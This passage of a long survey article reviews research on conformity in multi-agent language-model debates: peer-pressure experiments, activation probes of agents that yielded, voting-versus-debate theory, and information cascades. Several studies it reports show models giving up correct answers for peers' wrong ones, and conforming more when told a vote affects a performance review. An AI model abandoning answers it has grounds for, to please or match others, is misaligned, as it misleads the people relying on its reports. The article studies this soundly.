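Random changes between answers cannot explain much of this yielding, because the agents knew the facts and switched to the exact wrong answer their peers had given. The rates varied greatly between models and also by subject. In three of the four models, no agent gave in on the capital-city questions.

Agents that yielded still represented their original step in three of the four models when their own answer was visible, and in all four when it was hidden. With the logit lens, Ni and Zou found almost nothing in the same layers when the answer was visible. But the size of the readings depends on how many top tokens are counted. When Ni and Zou counted only the top 10, the reading with the answer visible fell to 12 points for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other models.

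The experiment does not show that these agents privately believed the answer was Madrid and only pretended to agree with their peers. The lens shows that a concept is active, and the question alone can activate it, since a model that processes the words "Sagrada Familia" may compute Spain whatever answer it then gives. The readings with the first answer hidden support this simpler explanation. Agents that yielded also represented the step associated with the peers' answer, so treating a represented step as a belief would implausibly mean that they believed both answers. A belief would also normally guide what an agent does, and here the represented step had not determined the answer.

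Ni and Zou took agents that had yielded to their peers and added the direction for the original step to their activations. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they added the direction for an unrelated entity. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, which is weak evidence given the uncertainty. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

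A low reading doesn't prove that an agent was persuaded, either. In three of the models, the original step almost disappeared when a coordinator told agents what to state regardless of their own view. The order gave them no reason to change that view, but it made the calculation unnecessary.

The method does not yet offer a way to correct a debate's result. Ni and Zou had three copies of a model debate freely, then compared votes based on the agents' stated answers with votes based on their activations. In the first round after the agents saw one another's answers, the stated votes were at least as accurate in every model. The effect of hiding an agent's first answer may be more useful to people designing debates. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less when they had written down their own judgment, and three of these models yielded less when they could see their first answer. Qwen3.5-4B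 rarely yielded when the transcript included this one line and nearly always yielded when it didn't. Llama yielded more when it could see its first answer, so showing it does not help every model.

### Scripted majorities and newer models

Most tests of conformity in models use scripted peers, as Asch did. In 2025 Zhiyuan Weng, Guikun Chen and Wenguan Wang published BenchForm, a benchmark that measures conformity on difficult reasoning tasks under several patterns of interaction. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) that BenchForm showed longer interaction and larger majorities can increase conformity.

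*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports a larger test of 23 openly available models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading that its peers disagreed. The percentages below are the shares of correct answers that the models gave up for their peers' wrong one.

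| Peers | General knowledge (MMLU) | Hard science (GPQA) | Factual recall (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

The test had no self-reflection control, but in 84% to 89% of the cases where a model abandoned its answer, it switched to the one its peers had named. Random instability would have spread the new answers more widely. Lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figures, since a model has little basis for keeping a guess. Of the answers that models kept when one peer disagreed wrongly, they still abandoned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA when four did.

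On MMLU, individual models' conformity rates ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. More accurate models conformed less, but larger ones did not. The link with accuracy was even clearer across MMLU's 57 subjects, where conformity fell steeply as the models' accuracy rose. On SimpleQA, models gave up numbers and dates more often than names of people. Models were more likely to give up answers they could only recall than answers they had some way of checking.

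In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion than Hao and his co-authors. They showed four small models responses from six scripted peers, and used a panel with divided opinions as the baseline. When all six peers were wrong, the share of correct answers that became wrong rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were correct, the share of wrong answers that became correct rose only from 32.7% to 51.5%.

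The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Questions that a model gets wrong tend to be harder, as Qu and his co-authors point out, so it is harder for peers to correct the model than to mislead it. The averages also hide large differences between models. Wrong peers raised Gemma-2-9B's error rate from 10.5% to 18.4%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 4.1% to 95.5%. A scripted panel can be unanimously wrong on every question, whereas when agents in a real debate are all wrong, the question is usually hard for all of them. Scripted tests can therefore show the effect of a wrong majority, but not how often one will form.

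Many of these tests also required the model to answer immediately. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found that 12 open models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 13.3% of the time when they had to answer immediately, and 6.7% when they first reasoned step by step. Leading models now usually reason before they answer, so the older figures probably overstate how often they give up correct answers on problems they can work through.

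*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) provides direct evidence on some of the leading models of late 2026, though from an unusual task. The study covered two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled a blank in sentences such as "the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ____". The experimenters asked each question 100 times to see how often a model chose each word. They then offered the model two plausible words and told it that the other participants had all chosen the one it preferred less.

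When the model had often produced both words itself, one other participant raised the share of the less preferred word by 22 percentage points, and ten participants raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Words that the model had never produced gained 30 points if they were close in meaning to its favourite word, and nothing if they were far from it in meaning.

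Current models still follow their peers, but mainly when choosing between answers they already find acceptable. Several words can complete the sentence about the soup, so accepting a peer's does no harm. The experiment cannot show how often these models give up a correct answer for a wrong one. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group might lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

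### Opinions and approval

Some experiments use questions with no correct answer. *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulated more than 2,500 debates on universal basic income, immigration, the death penalty, elite education and the gender pay gap. Agents argued for and against a proposal, and a GPT-4o agent instructed to remain neutral chose the most persuasive speaker after each of three turns.

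When all the debaters used the same model and one side had two agents against one, the neutral agent sided with the larger group in 62% of turns in one set of debates and 65% in another. Choi and his co-authors interpret this as conformity to the majority. But an observer who picked one of the three speakers at random would choose the larger side two-thirds of the time, so the result could arise without any pull towards the majority. The quality of the debaters mattered more than their number. One agent running on a large model usually beat two running on smaller ones, winning 66% of turns when it argued for the proposal and 58% when it argued against. The neutral agent also had no answer of its own to give up, which made it more like a judge than a member of the group.

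Bito and colleagues tested models for something like a wish for approval. They told each model that it was in a meeting of 20 people who had to choose between displaying an apple and a banana. They gave it a private preference and told it that several others preferred the other fruit. Four of six models conformed more when the ballot was public than when it was secret. When the models were also told that the vote would count in a performance review, conformity rose in five of the six, including GPT-5.1.

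Accuracy cannot explain these differences, because neither fruit is the right answer and the performance review gives no information about either fruit. This is the best evidence that models can show the outward pattern of normative influence, though it does not show that they want approval. A model that has learned from human writing how employees behave before a review may be continuing the story in its prompt. The cause may not matter much to someone designing a debate, who can leave public ballots and performance reviews out of the prompt either way.

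It is also unclear what kind of training produces conformity. Du and his co-authors noted that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may be a cause. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) proposes that rewarding cooperation in training may also make models defer to groups. But *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes results from 2025 in which instruction tuning reduced conformity sharply in the Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models, and slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. At least in those models, the tendency to conform seems to come from the original training on human text.

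### How much deference is too much?

In a scripted test, an agent fails whenever it adopts the peers' wrong answer. But the agent does not know that the peers are following a script. If everyone is right 70% of the time and errs independently, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, the odds that four peers who all disagree with the agent are right are

(0.7 / 0.3)⁴ × (0.3 / 0.7) = (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1,

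or about 93%. The agent should switch every time. By this standard, the models that kept three-quarters of their correct MMLU answers against four wrong peers were too stubborn. If the peers always make the same mistakes, however, the four count as only one. There is no correct rate of conformity without knowing how reliable and how independent the peers are, and most experiments do not tell the agent either.

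*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a task in which a reporter's reliability strictly limits how much a report should change a model's judgement. The model has to judge which of two urns a coloured chip came from, and a simulated reporter announces the colour of another chip. If the reporter tells the truth with probability *q*, the report can multiply the odds in favour of one urn by at most *q*/(1 − *q*). For a reporter who tells the truth 80% of the time, the limit is four. A model that changes its odds by more than this gives the report too much weight. *BASIL* (2025) applies a similar Bayesian standard to pressure from users, and separates changes that the evidence justifies from those it does not.

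Some of the deference in the experiments looks reasonable. The models Hussain and Nielbo tested were less able to check their answers on GPQA than on MMLU, and least able on SimpleQA. Across those three tests, in that order, the share of correct answers they kept against wrong peers fell from 74.9% to 41.1% to 17.8%, while the share of wrong answers they gave up for a correct one rose from 59.6% to 70.0% to 94.3%. An agent with little evidence of its own should listen more to others. This also explains why telling a model to be more independent has mixed results. One of the remedies proposed with BenchForm, which asks the model to reflect before settling on an answer, increased the share of correct answers kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but reduced useful corrections by 15.3 points.

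The clearest signs of excessive conformity come from experiments that change something irrelevant to the answer. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled their peers blue or green, though the colours had no connection with accuracy. The models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from peers of their own colour, 4.2% when it came from peers of the other colour, and 13.3% when there were no labels. The labels changed conformity less than similar ones do in people, but a rational agent would have ignored them. Most of the difference disappeared when the models reasoned first.

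In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested whether models change their answers when a wrong answer is repeated without being attributed to peers. Six small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) first answered a question. The prompt then repeated a claim such as "The answer is B" six times without giving a source. The claim named the wrong option that the model had found most plausible.

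| What the model read before answering again | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, from no one | 66.5% |
| The same answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the claim to ordinary people made it no more persuasive than leaving it unattributed. Even a wrong answer inside a corrupted log file changed 67.7% of correct answers. Much of what looks like social conformity in these models may therefore be a reaction to repeated text. This matters in a debate, where an answer can reappear in every round without new evidence. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one claim could be more persuasive than adding new speakers, although new speakers should count for more if they reached the answer independently. Nobody has yet shown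 how far these findings apply to the much larger models of 2026.

Peers' reasons can also sway a model more than they should. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had one peer insist on a wrong answer. GPT-4o accepted it 64.8% of the time. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added empty text that looked like reasoning but did nothing to solve the problem, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible false argument. The empty text instead lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate, from 23.8% to 11.8%. But a plausible false argument was more persuasive than empty text for all three models tested, and an agent that cannot find the error in such an argument cannot tell from the argument that it is false.

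Agents could reduce some of this excess by making better use of information they already have. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), models made poor use of their peers' track records and responded more to superficial cues in the current exchange. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents that received helpful or malicious advice during a task could tell the two apart, but often did not unless asked. When asked to estimate the value of the advised action, they gave helpful advice an average of 0.54 and malicious advice −0.47. Without that question, the malicious advice still swayed them.

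## Does convergence make the group less accurate than a simple vote?

The group usually decides by vote, so when an agent gives up its answer, the decision can change too. The simplest alternative to a debate is to ask several agents separately and take the most common answer. This is a nominal group made of models, and it takes less computation than a debate because no agent has to read what the others wrote. A debate is worth the extra computation only if it makes the group's vote more accurate.

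### Why voting works

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 0.6, and they make their mistakes independently. The majority is right whenever three or more agents are right, which has probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

The group is right 68.3% of the time, although each member is right only 60%. When one or two agents are wrong, the others usually outvote them. With 25 such agents, the majority would be right 84.6% of the time.

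If four of the five agents copy the fifth, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the group is also right only 60% of the time. The vote was more accurate than its members because they voted independently, and copying removes that independence. Even one agent copying another lowers the majority's accuracy to 64.8%. If two agents copy a third, those three always form a majority, so the group's accuracy falls to 60%.

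The effect on accuracy also depends on which answer the agents copy. If everyone switches to the answer that most of the group held at the start, the final vote has the same winner as the first, and the group is still right 68.3% of the time. But the supervisor loses information about how reliable that answer is. In this example, a 3–2 majority of independent agents is right 60% of the time and a unanimous group 88% of the time, and the supervisor can't tell which of these the group started with once everyone has joined the majority.

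Voting doesn't make a group accurate if its members are usually wrong. If each of the five agents were right 40% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority would be right only 31.7% of the time. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than a calculation that assumes independence suggests.

### What discussion does on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a mathematical model to ask whether discussion should improve answers at all. Each agent in the model has a weight for every possible answer, and a debate proceeds as follows:

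1. Each agent picks an answer at random, with a probability equal to that answer's share of the agent's total weight.
2. Each agent sees the answers of the agents it is connected to, as well as its own.
3. For every time an answer appears, the agent adds 1 to its weight for that answer.

If *c*(*k*) is the number of visible agents that chose answer *k*, the update rule is

new weight of *k* = old weight of *k* + *c*(*k*).

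The main theorem also assumes that an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents it can see. This holds when the agents are identical and all see one another. By the theorem, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer after the next round then equals its current belief, which makes the belief a martingale.

An urn shows why this happens. Put in three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Draw a ball at random, put it back, and add another of the same kind. With probability 3/5 the ball is a right one, and the urn then holds four right balls out of six. With probability 2/5 it is a wrong one, and the urn holds three right balls out of six. The expected share of right balls is

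3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5,

exactly what it was before. Drawing a ball corresponds to hearing an answer, and adding one corresponds to giving that answer more weight. Any single urn may drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the drifts cancel out on average.

The theorem is about average belief, and the majority vote can become less accurate even while that average stays the same. If the group with three right votes and two wrong ones votes immediately, its majority is right. If the drawing goes on for a long time first, right balls end up in the majority in only 11 of 16 cases. Urns that start with a wrong majority sometimes end with a right one, but agents that are right 60% of the time start with a right majority more often than a wrong one, so right majorities are lost more often than they are gained. Across all possible starting votes of five such agents, the urn ends with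 a right majority 63.5% of the time, compared with 68.3% for an immediate vote.

### When agents can check an argument

The update rule assumes that a wrong answer gains as much weight as a right one each time it appears. This assumption fails when agents can check the argument behind an answer. Suppose that drawing a right ball now adds two right balls, because agents can follow the proof and see that it works. The expected share of right answers rises from 60% to

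3/5 × 5/7 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 62.9%,

and keeps rising in later rounds. If the wrong answer is the more persuasive one and gains two balls instead, the share falls to 57.1%. Discussion can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which answers the agents find convincing.

Later theories add a signal of this kind. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses agents' stated confidence, which helps if they tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) uses each agent's private criticism of what its peers wrote, which helps if training has made that criticism correlate with the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a theory in which debate can outperform a majority vote because one good response can improve those that follow.

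Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat the evidence for an answer as extra votes. If the agents had no earlier preference, and four back the same wrong answer while one backs the right answer, the right answer wins only if its argument adds the equivalent of more than three votes. To measure how much arguments influence agents, they took saved debates between small models and changed only what one agent read from its peers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a correct peer's original response moved a previously wrong agent about as far as two short messages supporting the right answer. On a revised version of MMLU, the original response had more influence than three such messages.

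The agents could still be deferring to whatever answer a peer names. To test this, the experimenters removed the stated answers from correct and incorrect explanations of equal length. For both models on both tests, the correct explanations still moved the agents further towards the right answer than the incorrect ones did, so the agents were responding partly to the quality of the reasoning. But an argument with as much influence as two supporters will not usually outweigh four peers who are wrong.

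### Votes before and after debate

Choi, Zhu and Li also compared debate with voting on seven tests, using five copies of a small model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% on its own, 73.8% in the best of nine debate set-ups, and 76.9% with a vote alone. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The largest loss was on arithmetic, where a vote among the Qwen agents was right 99% of the time. When every agent could see all the others, accuracy fell to 76% after two rounds of debate and 67% after five. Debate did better than voting on a few tests, such as common-sense questions, where it raised Qwen's accuracy from 83.0% to 85.7%. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting differed by no more than two percentage points on all four tests.

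As the theory predicts, the average accuracy of individual agents hardly changed on several tests. But on formal logic, the average for Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over five rounds, which suggests that wrong arguments had an advantage there.

Some early evidence for debate may have come from how researchers scored the answers. When Choi, Zhu and Li used Du and colleagues' program to read answers to grade-school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they had agents write their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. Du and colleagues' program had missed more correct answers before the debate than after it.

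The debates lost accuracy because agents left correct majorities, not because they followed the majority, which is usually more accurate than a single agent. In one variant, agents whose answer matched the majority had to keep it in the next round. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds by about three points, to just below the plain vote.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams whose members differed in ability. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, and compared each team's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Each figure below is an average over five samples of 100 questions.

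| Team | Common sense | MMLU | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

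Debate lowered accuracy for all ten teams on common-sense questions and for seven on MMLU, but raised it for six in mathematics. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the pattern fits the theory, because an agent can check a calculation more easily than a common-sense judgment, such as what a worn-out product is known for.

The weaker member lowered accuracy more in a debate than in a vote. On all three tests, replacing one Llama agent with Mistral roughly doubled the accuracy lost by debating instead of voting. Two Llama agents that agree can outvote Mistral, but in a debate they also read its reasoning, and Wynn and colleagues found that models frequently switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading their peers' responses.

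Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu predicted part of this in 2024. Their theory describes a "tyranny of the majority", in which agents in the minority adopt the common answer whether or not it is correct. It also implies that mixing models of different ability should improve debate, but Wynn and colleagues found that mixing models often doesn't help. A mixed team benefits only if the weaker agents learn from the stronger ones more than the weaker agents mislead them, as in the team of one GPT and two Llama agents.

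### Debating against reconsidering alone

A comparison of votes before and after debate can't show whether the peers made the difference, since agents also change many answers when they reconsider alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the two effects with teams of ten copies of the same model. Every team answered in three rounds, under one of three conditions:

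- In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of its nine peers.
- In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer.
- In the noise condition, each agent read its peers' reasoning about unrelated problems.

The mathematics test was GSM-Hard, which puts large, unusual numbers into grade-school problems. The other test, here called MMLU-Hard, covered five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. The table gives the accuracy of the team's vote after the third round.

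| Test and model | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate was less accurate than self-correction in every row, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. It also used two to three times as many tokens. A single Qwen agent answered 25.6% of the GSM-Hard problems correctly, so an experimenter who hadn't run the controls might have credited debate with more than doubling the agent's accuracy.

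Qwen agents scored higher on GSM-Hard in the noise condition, where they read solutions to other problems, than in debate, where they read solutions to their own. Bertalanič and Fortuna caution that the solutions to other problems may have contained useful arithmetic methods.

Ministral did by far the worst. On GSM-Hard, its agents abandoned a correct answer 70% of the time after reading what their peers wrote. In 100 cases, a Ministral team solved a problem through self-correction but failed in debate. In 56 of those cases, most of the team had the right answer before the debate began. Ministral's agents agreed with one another less after debating than after self-correction, so this was not simple conformity. The peers' text seems to have disrupted their reasoning.

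Qwen's teams did converge. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of their agents gave their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. But the vote after debate was six points less accurate than the vote after self-correction. A supervisor who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have wrongly trusted the debating teams more.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that agents adopted their peers' most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. That figure comes from Qwen on MMLU-Hard, where 87.2% of a typical team already agreed before the debate, so it is little help in estimating how many agents gave in. They also measure the share of problems on which at least one agent had the right answer but the vote missed it. For Llama on MMLU-Hard, this share reached 24.3% after debate but was 41.7% after self-correction. A large share is therefore not a sign of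 harmful peer influence, since with ten agents and four options, at least one agent will often be right by luck. A better sign of harm is that right answers disappeared from the team altogether. At least one Qwen agent had the right answer on 87.7% of MMLU-Hard questions after self-correction, but on only 74.3% after debate.

These models were small, and their prompts asked for brief reasoning, so the losses for current leading models are probably smaller.

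### Where debate beat the vote

Zhao and colleagues found that debate was more accurate than voting on average when both used similar amounts of computation. They compared a vote among 20 separate answers with a vote among four agents after the third round of debate. Across eight tests, Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 71.6% with voting and 74.8% with debate, and OLMo-3-7B's was 58.2% and 60.1%. Most of Qwen's gain came from a set of 60 moral reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, its average gain shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Results on harder mathematics were mixed. On MATH500, debate was slightly worse than voting for Qwen and three points worse for OLMo. On AMC12, a set of competition problems, debate was 1.5 points better for Qwen and slightly worse for OLMo.

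Another comparison gives stronger evidence that talking itself helped. The experimenters applied the same final step, a vote followed by a judge, to the agents' answers before and after debate. Across several teams and tests, accuracy rose from 76.5% on the initial answers to 78.5% after three rounds. Since the final step didn't change, the two-point gain must come from the debate rounds, though some of it could come from agents reconsidering their own answers rather than learning from their peers.

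Zhao and colleagues also explain why such gains tend to be small. Debate improves on the first vote when the group adopts a right answer that only a minority, or nobody, held at first. It does worse when the group abandons a right answer that the majority held. Suppose the first vote is right on 70 out of 100 questions, and a minority has the right answer on ten more. A debate that recovers four of those ten answers but loses 5% of the 70 gains 4 questions and loses 3.5. The 40% recovery rate barely offsets the 5% loss rate because there are seven times as many right majorities to lose as minority answers to recover.

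Logic puzzles should suit debate, because agents can check each step. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. In one puzzle, Olivia says that exactly one of Rachel and Violet is telling the truth. If an agent argues that Rachel and Violet are both knights, its peers can work out that Olivia's statement is false, so she can't be a knight. Teams of three models discussed one character at a time, revised their answers, and then voted on each character's role.

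The experimenters varied the team's size and composition, the order and length of discussion, the difficulty of the puzzle, and whether agents could see one another's confidence. The strength and diversity of the models mattered most. Changing the order or showing confidence helped little. Pressure from the majority kept agents from correcting errors independently, but effective teams still overturned wrong majorities. The best predictor of improvement was whether agents changed their answers in response to valid reasoning. Debate can therefore correct a wrong majority, which a simple vote cannot, if the agents can recognise a good argument when the majority is against it.

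### Questions without an answer key

Some questions have no agreed answer, such as whether a policy is fair or which of two replies is more considerate. For these questions, researchers cannot measure whether discussion made the group more accurate, but they can test whether the verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as how many agents held each view at the start.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran this test with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as "globalism" versus "nationalism" and "cats" versus "dogs". In a typical run, the experimenters assigned a starting opinion to each of 50 copies of one model. They then repeatedly picked one copy, showed it a list of the other copies' opinions, and asked which of the two it supported.

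A simple formula described the choices of almost all the models. Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B, so that *m* runs from −1 to 1. The probability that an agent chooses A is

½ {1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and *h* measures its own bias towards A. Take β = 2 and *h* = 0.1. When opinion is evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. When 45 of the 50 agents support B, it chooses A only 6% of the time. A group in that position stays there, with more than 95% of its agents supporting B although each one leans towards A.

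A group can only get stuck like this if conformity is strong and bias is weak. In the formula, β must be greater than 1, and the size of *h* must be less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

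When Gemma groups started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently settled on self-identification. When 90% of the agents started with biological sex classification, almost all of them stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the groups always returned to renewable energy. De Marzo and colleagues also added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, and the group kept its new view on gender after those agents had left. Adding 225 such agents did not permanently change the group's view on energy. For some opinion pairs, adding fewer than 10% was enough for a lasting change.

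*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (ICML 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a related model. It predicts that a group will settle on a shared bias once conformity passes a threshold. The threshold depends on the agents' initial bias and on noise in the debate, such as randomness in models' word choice. Experiments supported this prediction, including on investment decisions and judging other models' output. The shift to a shared bias was less abrupt when the group mixed different agents. The role of noise is less settled, because De Marzo and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied the randomness of two models' answers over a modest range.

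In the title of De Marzo and colleagues' paper, "misalignment" means only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even split, such as dogs instead of cats. The agents gave no reasons, had no memory of their earlier opinions, and had to answer with little or no reasoning, so they were more like people reading an opinion poll than people having a debate.

The experimenters also chose the starting opinions. If 50 agents each chose A with probability 0.6, 45 of them would almost never start out supporting B. In a group of five, however, B would have a majority 31.7% of the time. Most debates use small groups, which could therefore start with a wrong majority by chance, and strong conformity would then make that majority harder to reverse.

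## Does whoever speaks first decide the outcome?

Even when agents answer separately, a small group can start with a wrong majority by chance. In a sequential debate, a single wrong answer can create that majority, because the second agent reads the first agent's answer before giving its own, and the third agent reads both. Three matching answers may therefore reflect only one agent's judgment.

### How one answer spreads

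*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how whoever speaks first can decide the outcome even among people who reason well and feel no pressure to conform. In the model, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has a private signal, which points to the better option with a fixed probability. They also see what earlier people chose, but not the signals behind those choices. An information cascade starts when someone's best choice no longer depends on their own signal.

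Suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time.

1. The first person follows their signal.
2. If the second person's signal agrees with the first person's choice, they choose the same option. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced, so they toss a coin.
3. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts afresh. If they chose alike, the third person copies them, whatever their own signal.

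The third person is right to copy two matching choices, even against their own signal. If the first choice was correct, the second person agrees with it with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, so both choose the right option with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. A similar calculation gives 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195 for the wrong option. Two matching choices are therefore about 3.1 times as likely to be right as wrong, compared with 2.3 times for a single signal. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied whatever their own signal, so they learn nothing from the third choice and copy too, as does everyone after them.

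In the remaining 21% of cases, the first two people disagree and the process starts again with the next pair. The probability that the sequence settles on the right option is therefore

0.595 / (0.595 + 0.195) = 0.753.

If eleven people with equally good signals voted independently, their majority would be right 92.2% of the time. A majority of three independent voters would be right 78.4% of the time, which is still better than the sequence. Adding people to the sequence doesn't help, because nobody contributes new evidence once the copying starts.

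The first person to speak strongly influences the result. If they are wrong, the sequence settles on the wrong option 73.6% of the time. If the eleven members vote instead and one particular member is wrong, the vote is wrong 15.0% of the time.

A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little evidence. In this example, a newcomer whose own signal is right more than 75.3% of the time should ignore the cascade and follow that signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if people could see one another's signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence would change the group's behaviour. Debating agents give reasons for their answers, which might protect them in the same way. But the reasons help only if they contain evidence that the agent found for itself, and an agent that adopts a peer's answer and then writes a justification for it adds none.

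### Early choices among models

Language models acting in sequence can follow early choices even when they see no reasons for them. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models on a list of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended any songs it liked. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. The study used eight separate runs of 720 agents for each way of displaying these counts.

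When the list put the most recommended songs at the top, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted later agents' recommendations better than the independent agents' choices did for all 13 models. When the songs appeared in random order, this held for 12 of the 13. More capable models departed less from their independent choices.

In the human experiment that inspired this one, popularity moved back towards people's independent preferences in 15 of 16 runs. With the models, it did not do so consistently. The comparison is loose because the people listened to songs and decided for themselves how many to try. Agents also could not recommend a song they had not picked, so early popularity affected what they read as well as what they thought of it.

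### A strong agent among weaker ones

Agents in a debate see arguments, so they may recognise a better answer even when it comes late. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested this with teams of one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model, where the strong agent spoke either first or last in every round. The experiments used ten pairings of models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash as the strong agent, and 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. After four rounds, the majority of the final answers decided the result. Only the agent that opened the first round answered without reading another agent's response.

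To measure influence, Xu and colleagues also asked each model every question alone. They then compared the two sides on the questions where the strong and weak models had answered differently alone and the group settled on one of those answers. These were about 45% of the questions.

| Benchmark | Strong agent prevailed when first | Strong agent prevailed when last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Group accuracy, strong agent last |
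|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 82.2% | 63.2% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 74.8% | 53.6% | 60.7% | 58.6% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81.1% | 45.2% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra problems) | 81.4% | 73.3% | 85.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 79.8% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 66.4% |

Speaking first gave an agent more influence but did not decide the outcome. On average, the strong agent won most disagreements even when it spoke last. Speaking order mattered least in algebra, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation whenever it speaks.

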